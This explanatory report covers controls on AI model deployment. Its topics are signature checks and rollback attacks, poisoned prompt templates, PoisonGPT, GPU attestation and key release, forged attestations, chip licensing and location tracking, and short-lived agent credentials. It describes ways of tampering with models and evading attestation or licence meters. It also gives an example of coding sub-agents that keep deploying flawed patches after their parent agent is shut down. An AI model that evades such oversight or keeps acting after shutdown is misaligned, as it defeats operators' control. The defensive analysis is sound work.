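Hashing a model during the download adds almost no time because one processor core can hash data much faster than the disk and network can supply it. Hashing afterwards requires reading the whole model again. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep a 14 GB model in memory and reread it quickly, but it had to read the 140 GB model from disk a second time, which added almost 20 minutes.

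The 53.4% is therefore partly a result of the hardware. The disk was rated at 125 MiB per second, so reading 140 GB would take about 18 minutes, close to the delay he measured. A faster disk or more memory would shorten the delay. The result for hashing during download should apply more widely, because it requires only that hashing be faster than the download. Neither figure includes the time to verify the signature itself, which he did not measure. That time doesn't depend on the model's size, but the keyless method can add some network delay.

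Sigstore's operator hashes files that are already on the disk, so it has to read them separately. With a very large model on modest hardware, a team might be tempted to leave off the label to avoid that read.

The one argument for the slower method is that it catches changes made to the model after download. A hash computed during download covers the bytes as they arrive, but the server later reads its own copy from the disk. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and ideally again just before loading it into memory. For most companies, hashing during download is still the sensible check to start with, since a team under pressure is less likely to switch off a check that adds no delay.

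### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a publisher signs version 1 of a customer-service model, then discovers that a certain phrase makes the model reveal other customers' records, so it trains and signs version 2. An attacker who can write to the storage replaces the new files with version 1 and its original signature. Every hash matches and the signature is genuine and from the right signer, so the gate starts the faulty model. Checking the public log doesn't reveal the swap, because version 1's signature is properly recorded there.

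Security engineers call this a rollback attack. It works because a signature proves who released the files, but not that they are the release the administrator wanted. A pinned digest stops it, since January's files have a different digest from May's. But someone must update the pin at every release, and Kliukovkin says pinning does not yet work well with addresses on the Hugging Face model hub whose contents can change. For signatures, his proposal would also check the model's name and, where available, its version. He leaves open how a gate should determine whether a signed version is still current.

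Sigstore's operator has no option to pin a digest. As a partial substitute, the pinned identity can be an automated workflow at a particular version tag. If the publisher creates a new tag for each release and signs from it, a gate configured for May's tag will reject January's model.

A gate that checks only for a broad identity, such as a large publisher's, will accept any model that publisher has signed in place of the one the engineer chose.

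The check can also cover too few files. The manifest can include everything in the directory, and a full comparison exposes even an added file, because it appears in the new list but not in the signed one. CoSAI also allows a partial check, which makes sense when a hub offers the same model in several formats and the server needs only one. But someone might check only the weights, which seem to be the model, and skip the small text files that the server also loads, such as the templates that arrange a user's message into the form the model receives. Some of the code that handles prompts and answers may not be in the directory. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of fifteen deployed systems by altering only such code and its configuration files. The check should therefore cover every file that can affect the output, and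 the code around the model needs its own signature.

Files can also change after they pass the signature check. In KServe, the containers in a pod share the disk that holds the verified model. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access, but a malicious container in the same pod, or a person with permission to run commands there, could still alter the files. If the server then crashes, Kubernetes may restart only the server's container and not rerun the init container, so the server loads the altered files without a check.

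The obvious remedy is to keep checking the model while the server runs. Kliukovkin mentions a prototype mode of Sigstore's operator that does this from a sidecar, a container that runs beside the server. Kubernetes does not start the server until the init container succeeds, but it does not stop a running server because a sidecar has found a bad hash. Unless someone connects the sidecar to a mechanism that shuts down the server, a failed recheck may only produce a log entry while the altered model continues to answer queries.

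Finally, a harmful model may carry a genuine signature from its publisher. Google (2023) argued for model signing partly in response to PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google argued that such a model would either fail verification or lead investigators to whoever signed it. The fake fails verification if the administrator has pinned the original developer, but a harmful model passes if the administrator has pinned the wrong party or the trusted developer trained the harmful behaviour in. The signature is then useful only afterwards, as evidence of where the model came from.

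CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that publishers attach signed claims about these properties, such as a score on a named test. A gate could then refuse any model without a high enough score, but it would check only that the publisher had claimed the score and would not repeat the test. If the claim later proves false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that publisher less in future, though the model may have been running for months by then.

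## Releasing a model's decryption key only to verified hardware

A signature check can keep an altered model from starting on a cluster, but it leaves the model's files readable, so anyone who copies them can run them on a machine that doesn't check signatures. A publisher can prevent this by encrypting the weights and storing the decryption key with a remote service. The service releases the key only to a machine that has proved what hardware and software it is running, and a machine without the key can't run the model.

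### Memory that the machine's owner cannot read

Encrypting the files on disk is not enough, because a processor must decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever administers the machine could then read them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. On servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. If it is confidential, the processor encrypts its memory with a key specific to that virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the design treats the cloud company's staff and software as possible attackers. The design doesn't protect against shutdown, since whoever controls the server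 can always switch it off.

Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which lie outside the main processor's protected memory. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its GPUs, starting with the H100. Red Hat (2026) lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations as having this mode, with Rubin to follow. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt the data that passes between them. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but a firewall blocks outside access to most of the GPU's memory.

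The protection slows the transfer of a model to the GPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) puts the encrypted transfer rate at about 4 GB per second, so a 70 GB model would take about 18 seconds to reach the GPU. The computation then runs at normal speed.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

When the GPU powers on, secure boot uses a root of trust built into the chip to check NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the chip runs it. Like a model signature, this check alone can't prevent a rollback to a flawed older version.

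In measured boot, the hardware stores a hash of each component, called a measurement, as the component loads. This does not stop any component from loading, but the hardware can later sign the measurements with its own key and send them to another party as an attestation. The recipient can then decide whether the loaded firmware version is still acceptable.

### One startup on an H100

Before the virtual machine starts, the server's software switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, and the GPU's firmware wipes whatever the previous user left in memory. A program inside the virtual machine, the verifier, then checks the GPU. Combining the accounts of Gu and colleagues and Nertney, the startup goes like this:

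1. The verifier authenticates the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into every chip and destroys all other copies. Five certificates connect the key that signs this GPU's reports to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the service can answer "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
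3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements. It must include a random number chosen for this check, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values, which are the measurements expected for this driver and firmware. It checks their signature and revocation status, then compares them with the report. A GPU in developer mode can fail here. That mode leaves performance counters open, which could leak information about the work in progress.
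5. If everything passes, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

A check can pass even when some measurements don't match. NVIDIA also offers a hosted verifier, and according to Nertney, a policy can accept mismatches that the verifier's owner already knows about. Anyone relying on a pass needs to know which policy produced it.

### Marking the GPU ready by hand

NVIDIA states in the documentation for its attestation software that the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The user or the management software must run an administrator's command before the GPU can accept work, and that command doesn't take an attestation report as input. Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* tells customers to run the command after every reboot but includes no attestation step. A customer who followed only that page would have a GPU marked "ready" without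 anyone having checked its firmware.

This makes some sense because the virtual machine belongs to the cloud company's customer, who wants protection from the cloud company and gains nothing by skipping the check. The flag becomes misleading only when a third party relies on it. Suppose a publisher lets a hospital run the publisher's medical model on the hospital's own server. The hospital's administrator can set the flag, so the publisher learns from "ready" only that someone with administrator's rights ran a command.

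Automating verification helps somewhat. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a setup that runs the verifier before any container starts, but the publisher would still need evidence that the hospital hadn't removed that step.

### Keeping the key elsewhere

With a key service, the publisher decides, on a machine it controls, whether to release the decryption key. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights and may copy them freely. At startup, its virtual machine creates a new key pair in protected memory and requests the decryption key from the service. The service sends back a random number. The virtual machine then obtains a report covering the number and the new public key from the main processor, and another report from the GPU.

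Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, in which its own service checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel's service returns a signed token, which Intel suggests customers can use for releasing keys. The key service applies the publisher's policy to the results:

release the key if: processor report valid ∧ GPU report valid ∧ software on the approved list ∧ number returned = number sent

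If all four conditions hold, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can decrypt the message.

The service must choose the random number itself, because a dishonest hospital that could choose it might reuse one from an old report that had passed. In Nertney's workflow, NVIDIA's software kit generates the number, which suits users who are checking a GPU for themselves.

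The policy must also cover the software in the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a GPU result contains, such as the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match. A genuine GPU would therefore pass even if an administrator could log in to the virtual machine and copy the decrypted weights. With Intel's processor report, a verifier can also check the virtual machine's measurements, so the publisher can approve only software that allows no logins and never writes the decrypted weights to disk.

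Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, apply the same principle to passwords for accounts with outside model providers. Their gateway needs these passwords to forward users' requests to the providers, and it runs in an enclave, a TEE for a single program. The owner of an account sends the password only after checking a fresh attestation and the enclave's public key. If the gateway restarts with an empty password store, it can't use the account until the owner sends the password again. Their prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests.

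Key release is much harder to bypass than the label-based signature check in Kubernetes, because an engineer who skips attestation gets only encrypted files. The files also stay encrypted if the verifier crashes before it produces a result.

### When NVIDIA's services do not answer

The drawback is that every startup depends on outside services, even when the verifier runs locally. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still uses NVIDIA's revocation and reference-value services.

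NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists the errors that the hosted verifier can return. Each comes with an empty set of claims, so a key service that insists on a passing result will refuse. The outcome during an outage depends on whether the verifier has a stored copy of what it needs:

| Situation at startup | Verifier's result | Key service |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation service answers "revoked" or "unknown" | Error | Refuses |
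| Revocation service is offline, no stored answer | Error | Refuses |
| Revocation service is offline, stored "good" answer still usable | Pass, if the other checks pass | Releases the key |
| Reference-value service is offline, no stored copy | Error | Refuses |
| Reference-value service is offline, stored copy available | Pass, if the other checks pass | Releases the key |

The cause of a refusal isn't always clear. In Nertney's 2023 workflow, any failure of the reference-value service produced the message "Unsupported Driver Version", which could have led someone to reinstall a good driver. The troubleshooting guide has separate codes for a failed download and a missing file.

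Stored answers keep servers starting during an outage, but they add revocation lag. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the software can store a revocation answer for this long:

storage time = min(operator's limit, time until the answer's next update)

If a verifier can reuse stored answers for up to six hours, it may rely on a "good" answer from 09:00 until 15:00, even if NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 09:05. If it issues a token just before 15:00 and the key service accepts that token for another hour, the GPU could still obtain a key almost seven hours after the revocation.

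Reference values have no such built-in limit. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the main standards body for the Internet, notes that NVIDIA's service sends no instructions about storage, so each client decides how long to keep a copy. Attestations can also be slow to reflect security updates. When Intel updates the components its TEEs depend on, all the parties involved must install the new versions before attestation can confirm them, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

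For sites with no Internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores both kinds of data on the premises. Nertney warned that local revocation data can be out of date. A hospital that runs its own store could also delay the update to keep using a revoked GPU until the stored answers expired.

An outage doesn't affect a model that is already running unless something forces a restart. Google Cloud warns that restarting one of NVIDIA's background services can disrupt the secure connection and require a reboot. The virtual machine then loses the decrypted weights and has to attest again. If NVIDIA's revocation service is down and the verifier has no stored answer, even a brief fault at the hospital will keep the model offline until the service returns.

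### Revocation after the key has been released

After revocation, the key service can refuse new requests, but it can't take back a key it has already sent. Wang and Tian point out the same limit in their gateway, where an old enclave keeps its keys until it stops, even if it has been removed from the list of available instances.

Their gateway has a second safeguard because the model provider can cancel the password that the enclave holds, but decrypted weights work without anyone's approval. If the publisher learns at noon that the hospital's GPU has a compromised certificate, the model that started at nine will keep answering questions.

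NVIDIA recommends that users stop using a GPU whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement, so a person has to act. An administrator can run a command that takes the GPU out of the ready state, and only a reboot makes it ready again. Shutting down the virtual machine also works, since its memory keys are then lost. But the hospital controls both steps, and the publisher encrypted the weights partly to avoid depending on the hospital.

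The publisher could approve only software that contacts the key service every hour and erases the weights if it gets no renewal. The hospital couldn't remove this rule without changing the software's measurement and losing access to the key at the next start. The software would need a clock that the hospital couldn't slow down, and an outage at the key service would stop every copy of the model within an hour. That seems acceptable for a model that would be dangerous if stolen, but probably not for one that alerts staff on a hospital ward.

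### Forged attestations

Key release also depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and under $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the extracted signing keys came from fully updated machines and that there was no evidence of real attacks. The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that GPU attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine, so an attacker who can fake the virtual machine can run AI workloads with no protection.

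One forged report could be enough for a publisher to lose control of its model. The key service would send the key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could copy the decrypted weights, and no later revocation would recover them. The likelihood depends on where the machine is. An attacker at a large cloud company would have to get past guards or recruit an insider to reach the machine, while a hospital that runs the model in its own basement already has physical access.

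AMD and Intel both consider such attacks outside what their products promise to stop. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the finding doesn't change its position. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025, and the company acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement. NVIDIA's position is a little more awkward because Nertney's paper listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal for the H100.

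Updates are unlikely to repair existing machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that the weakness will last for the life of the hardware. Vendors do sometimes fix more than they promise to. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, lists fixes from December 2025 for a different problem that also required physical access. Guarding the building would not prevent every forgery either, since Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that other researchers had forged AMD attestations without physical access.

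The most promising remedy is to check who owns the machine as well as what it is running. The Ritual employee notes that an attestation from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a home basement, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the machine is its own. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A key service could then release keys only to machines whose owners it trusts to guard them. According to the Ritual employee, a factory reset would give the machine a new identity and invalidate old endorsements, so an owner could recover after a theft of keys.

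The proposal was still a draft in July 2026. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced the first version of a tool for producing ownership statements, but so far it only extracts machines' identities. Ownership statements wouldn't solve the hospital's case anyway, because they would correctly name the hospital as the owner, and it is the hospital that might copy the weights.

### What attestation leaves out about the model

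NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That description is reasonable for hardware and firmware, but it could easily mislead readers about the model, because none of the measurements concerns the model's behaviour. Even if the approved software also checked a hash of the weights, a model trained to do harm would pass, just as it would pass a signature check.

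Wang and Tian note that attestation establishes which program is running but not what a particular request was authorised to do, so their gateway checks a separate set of rules for each request.

Confidential mode can also make bad behaviour harder to notice. The isolation that stops a cloud company from copying the weights also stops it from reading the model's prompts and answers in memory, and NVIDIA switches off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. A publisher that wants to monitor the model must therefore build monitoring into the approved software before releasing the key.

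## AI chips that need a licence to run

A key service can withhold one publisher's model from a machine, but the machine can still run any other model. Offline licensing would build the check into the AI chip, which would do no work until it found a signed licence. Each licence would allow only a fixed amount of computation. Two research teams proposed the idea in January 2024, one at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. Later that year, Petrie worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). A manufacturer could add it to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

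### From secure boot to an empty meter

Petrie's licence is a small file that contains the ID of one chip, the licence's own ID number, and the number of clock cycles it allows. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits.) The regulator signs the file with its private key. From then on, the chip works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The chip completes secure boot, which rejects any firmware without the manufacturer's signature.
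2. The firmware searches local memory for a valid, unused licence. The chip ID must match, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must make sense (a negative number fails), and the regulator's signature must verify. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who swaps in a different key breaks the manufacturer's signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute.
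4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number in secure storage and then adds the allowance to its meter. The order matters, because a power cut between the two actions costs the owner a licence instead of providing a free one.
5. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

None of this requires a network connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip IDs to the regulator and load the licences by hand. Petrie would ideally let each chip store several licences, so that a long job doesn't stop while the owner waits for the next one.

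### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in 7.7 days. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track the time a chip is in use, which is simple to regulate. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a chip could also meter arithmetic operations, energy or data transfers.

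With a meter that counts operations, the life of a licence depends on how busy the chip is:

days = allowance ÷ (operations per second at full speed × share of capacity in use × 86,400)

A licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days, on a chip running constantly at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. Chips rarely run at peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, the same licence would last about 75 days.

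A chip's clock usually keeps running while the chip waits, so a licence that counts clock cycles and is sized for 30 days would last about 30 days whether the chip is working or waiting. That suits a regulator who wants to know when each chip will next need a new licence. Counting operations is better for limiting how much AI training somebody can do.

### Expiry without a revocation service

A chip that is never online can't ask whether the regulator has withdrawn its licence. An expiry date would help only if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't set back. The meter avoids both problems because the chip only has to count its own work. To revoke permission, the regulator simply doesn't issue the next licence, and the revocation lag is the time the chip takes to use up what it already has:

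lag = (allowance on the meter + allowances of unused stored licences) ÷ rate of use

Suppose a chip has just started a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations and has two more in memory when the regulator stops issuing licences to its owner. It can run for another 90 days at full use, or 225 days at 40%. The stored licences carry no date, so they would still work if the owner stored the chip for three years first. To limit stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators could require an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

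Thieves would get less use from a chip than owners who have lost their permission. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the allowance on its meter when it powers off, so a thief who unplugs it gets only the unused licences in its memory. Honest owners lose their allowance this way too, so a power cut on the second day of a 30-day licence wastes the other 28 days.

A regulator could discover a dangerous training run, refuse all further licences, and still be unable to stop the run from finishing, because even one month's allowance lets a large cluster do a great deal of computation. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers train on more than 100,000 H100s. If 100,000 chips had each just started a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations, together they could still perform 2.6 × 10^26. A former US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

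Smaller licences would shorten the lag, but they clash with the most secure way of recording which licences a chip has used. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. The table assumes 200 spare fuses, one fuse per licence, full use, no power cuts and no stored licences:

| Length of licence | Licences per chip per year | Most that 100,000 chips can compute after a cut-off | Time until the fuses run out |
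|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 8.6 × 10^24 operations | 200 days |
| 7 days | 52 | 6.0 × 10^25 operations | 3.8 years |
| 30 days | 12 | 2.6 × 10^26 operations | 16 years |

A weekly licence looks like the best compromise on these numbers, given that O'Gara and colleagues assume AI chips last around three years. But one unplanned restart a week would double the number of licences needed and use up the fuses in under two years.

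Petrie has an alternative for chips without secure storage. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data for the regulator to sign. The chip then needs no record of old approvals, but its owner has to reach the regulator after every restart.

### What the gate depends on

The mechanism is firmware, so an owner who can load different firmware can remove it. Secure boot blocks modified firmware but not a rollback to a version from before licensing. To prevent that, the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up. Chips already in use keep running without a licence until somebody installs the new firmware and raises that number. The owner is best placed to do this but may not want to. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update if they can, or that it become a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

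A flaw in one licensed version of the firmware can also undermine the scheme, because any chip whose minimum version is low enough can run that version indefinitely.

Secure storage is just as important. If the licence record were kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy it before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, making the licence look unused. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this rollback.

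Anyone with the regulator's private signing key can issue licences for every chip, and anyone with the manufacturer's can sign firmware that doesn't check for licences. A corrupt employee at the manufacturer could do the same damage without stealing a key. Petrie proposes that several regulators share responsibility for signing licences, with perhaps two-thirds of them required to sign each one. With three regulators, a thief would need two keys, and chips could still get licences if one office went offline.

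Finally, the meter has to count correctly and the halt has to work. An attacker with access to the circuit board might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signal. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He concedes that a firmware-only design is open to physical attack, but hopes such attacks would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

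He inferred from a product brief that the H100 already had the features he rates as most important, but he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version would take six, and deployment would be possible within a year.

### The 2025 assessment

O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, were more cautious. In an assessment that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, they described research on AI chip licensing as "currently nascent". The nearest commercial precedent they found was Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra processor functions. They left basic design questions open, including what to meter, how large each licence should be, whether secure boot is strong enough, and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

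The main difficulty is that the likely attacker owns the chip. Chip security usually protects a user's secrets from other people, but a licence check has to withstand the user, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. Much of the existing research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure has to let out a lot of heat. False alarms that are rare on one chip could also regularly interrupt a cluster of thousands. The microscopes and ion beams that attackers use are getting cheaper.

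How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. A cloud company that would lose its supplier if inspectors caught it cheating has good reason not to tamper with the meter. A government that doesn't mind being caught could spend whatever it takes to do so. Petrie's design therefore seems plausible for cloud companies but weak against such governments. That is a problem because hostile governments are a large part of the reason for controlling chip exports.

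### The dispute over off-switches

The main argument for a chip that can stop working is that it would help with enforcement. A stolen chip would soon be useless, and a smuggler would have to keep lying to a regulator to obtain licences. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments with reliable controls inside the chips might have less need to extend export bans to more countries. That could appeal to manufacturers, which would have more customers.

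NVIDIA has campaigned against the idea. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company said in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features are dangerous vulnerabilities. This objection only partly applies to offline licensing. A licensing rule could be public, and the regulator cannot send a stop command to an offline chip, but code that can halt a chip does give attackers a new target.

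An attacker who stole the regulator's key could exploit Petrie's own numbering rule by signing a licence with the highest possible number. If the attacker got a rival's chip to accept this licence, the chip would then reject every genuine one, because their numbers would all be lower. A limit on how far the number can jump would weaken this attack, but designers may not think of every such flaw before millions of chips are in use.

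Opponents also point to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with built-in government access to voice messages. Only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The comparison is imperfect, since a licence doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. It is more persuasive as a warning that buyers may avoid chips they don't trust. A hospital in India that bought licensed American chips would need a foreign regulator's approval every month for as long as it used them, and might well prefer a slower chip without that condition.

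The regulator would also be a single point of failure. Petrie counts it as an advantage that regulators could delay licences broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. A strike, a cyberattack or a fire at the licensing office could delay them too, and chips would halt in the same way once they used up their allowance. Larger licences would give the regulator more time to recover, but they would also lengthen the revocation lag.

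Licensing makes most sense where the alternative is no sale at all, for example in countries with a high risk of smuggling. A buyer there might accept depending on a licence in return for the chips. Requiring licences for every AI chip in the world would impose the same risks on owners who are unlikely to smuggle them.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which concerns where exported chips are located rather than whether they have permission to run. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not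 endorsed the chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Eastland's sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes to the measures. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to issue a final rule. Exported AI chips for data centres would need a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The text accepts periodic inspections, signed statements from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks over a network, so the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

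In a network check, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a faster connection, such as a satellite link, can make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner who extracts the chip's private key could also have another chip answer from the approved location.

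If a check fails to confirm where a chip is, the final rule may require someone to report the failure to the Commerce Department after a reasonable time for repairs. The chip keeps working in the meantime. In terms of the general rule for gates, an "unknown" result would trigger a report instead of a refusal to run.

Nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area). This clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring them, and another clause preserves any other enforcement powers the Secretary has. The Act also calls for yearly studies of ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could give a future Secretary reason to revisit off-switches.

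Supporters and opponents of the Act disagree about whether location checks work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that working prototypes already exist on H100s and quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do it but never put anything in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

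### Fleet Intelligence

Since then, NVIDIA has started to require some location checks itself. Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software that the company presented in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings such as power use and temperature to NVIDIA's cloud. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can help US officials verify which chips a company has and where they are.

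NVIDIA's location-tracking software for AI GPUs can't block anything. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if the company found smuggled GPUs in China through the software, it could not turn them off.

The evidence the program collects also has gaps. The program runs on the customer's server, so a smuggler can leave it off, and NVIDIA then learns only that a chip has stopped reporting. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists attestation only for the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100 and H200. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one leading developer might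 use for a single training run. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, which would catch some of what the software misses, but it has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to comply.

### Foster's proposal for a licence to operate

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which covers only chip tracking. In 2025 he planned a bill that would both track chips and keep unlicensed ones from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter proposal the following year, Infobae reported. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

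His timing may be good, because his party takes control of the House in January and he says a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of NVIDIA suspected of smuggling chips to China, has increased support among his colleagues. He will have to decide whether a chip must contact a licensing service or can carry its licence with it, as in Petrie's design. A live service could cut off a chip within minutes, but it would be vulnerable to outages and would not work in data centres that stay offline for security.

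### What a licence says about the computation

A licence in Petrie's design specifies a chip and an amount of computation, but has no field for a purpose. The regulator could ask about purpose, location and ownership in the application, but the answers would not become part of the licence, and the chip could not check them.

Petrie left this out because he wanted only to turn chips on or off. He compares his design with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA built into some of its graphics cards in 2021. Those cards had to distinguish mining from other work, so he expects licensing to be simpler to build.

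More detailed meters would reveal a little more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring how much data passes between chips, since large training runs involve a lot of it. But this also rises when many chips share the work of answering users' questions with a finished model. Even a meter that could identify training perfectly would not show what the model was for. A company could obtain licences for drug research, then rent the chips to someone training a model to write malware, and the meters would count down at the same rate.

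## Short-lived credentials for AI agents and how fast they can be cut off

A chip in Petrie's design could keep computing for months on licences its owner had already stored. An AI agent can call several tools in a second and needs a much faster cut-off, so agents usually carry credentials that last an hour or less. Even an hour is long when something has gone wrong. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that sends out 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software and then starts producing patches with security flaws. The operator shuts the coding agent down, but each sub-agent has its own one-hour token and keeps deploying bad code until the token expires.

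### Presenting a token to a tool

An access token is a credential that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf. An authorisation server issues it and the service checks it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how this works for tools that agents reach over a network. Suppose an agent wants to read invoices on a file server:

1. The agent's client software calls the file server without a token. The server replies with the error code 401 and the address of a document that names its authorisation server.
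2. The client sends the user to the authorisation server and names the file server it wants to use. The user logs in and approves.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for a new access token.
4. The client calls the file server again with the access token in the request's header. It must include the token in every request.

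The server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for this server, so a token for the calendar fails at the payroll system. If a token is invalid or has expired, the server must return a 401. If the token is valid but lacks the permissions the request needs, the server should return a 403 and list those permissions. The client can then ask for a broader token.

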